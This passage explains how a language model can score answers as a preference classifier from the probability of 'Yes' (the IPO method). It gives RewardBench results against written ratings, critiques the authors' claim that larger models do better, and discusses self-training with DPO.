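A language model can also act as a preference classifier without any training on preference pairs. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, show the model one answer at a time and, like Razin and colleagues, base the score on the probability of "Yes". They divide it by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No":

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

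In one example, the task was to write a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers. A correct program scored 0.67, and one that returned the wrong value for the second number scored 0.35. The model scores each answer separately, so it has no position bias and can't represent cyclic preferences.

The table compares it on RewardBench with an older method that asks the model to write out a rating of up to 5.

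| Model | Chat | Code | Maths | Safety | Average | Average with written ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.3 | 42.6 | 91.5 | 70.0 | 59.9 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.1 | 67.2 | 98.2 | 80.2 | 76.9 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.6 | 73.9 | 55.0 | 87.9 | 69.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.3 | 83.1 | 56.2 | 93.2 | 77.7 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3 | 70.9 | 96.2 | 83.9 | 78.1 | 17.4 |

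Written ratings did worse than guessing because the models often gave both answers the same rating, which counts as a mistake. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that using the single most likely rating instead of the average lowered accuracy by 8.7% to 17.5%, again mainly because of ties.

Garg and colleagues conclude that larger models consistently do better, but in their results Llama 3.2 3B beats Llama 3 8B by almost eight points. On maths, one small model outscores a larger model from the same family by 43 points, and it may be responding to the style of the answers instead of their correctness. The researchers also selected the best prompt for each category, which probably raised the scores.

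Preference training still improves such models a lot. In the 2026 paper on ordinal ratings, training with quality levels raised Qwen 2.5 32B's score on RewardBench from 69.6% to 90.9%. GPT-4o, a larger model that was only prompted, averaged 71.3 over the paper's four benchmarks, while the best ordinal classifier averaged 74.2. These general-purpose models date from 2024, so the figures probably understate what prompting can achieve with current ones.

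Garg and colleagues also used the method to train a model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, ranks them by their "Yes" scores and learns from the resulting pairs with DPO. They report results comparable to training on pairs ranked by a strong reward model. However, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that generators trained on a fixed set of pairs wrote worse answers than generators trained on their own fresh outputs, even though the fixed-pair generators were better at telling which of two answers people preferred.
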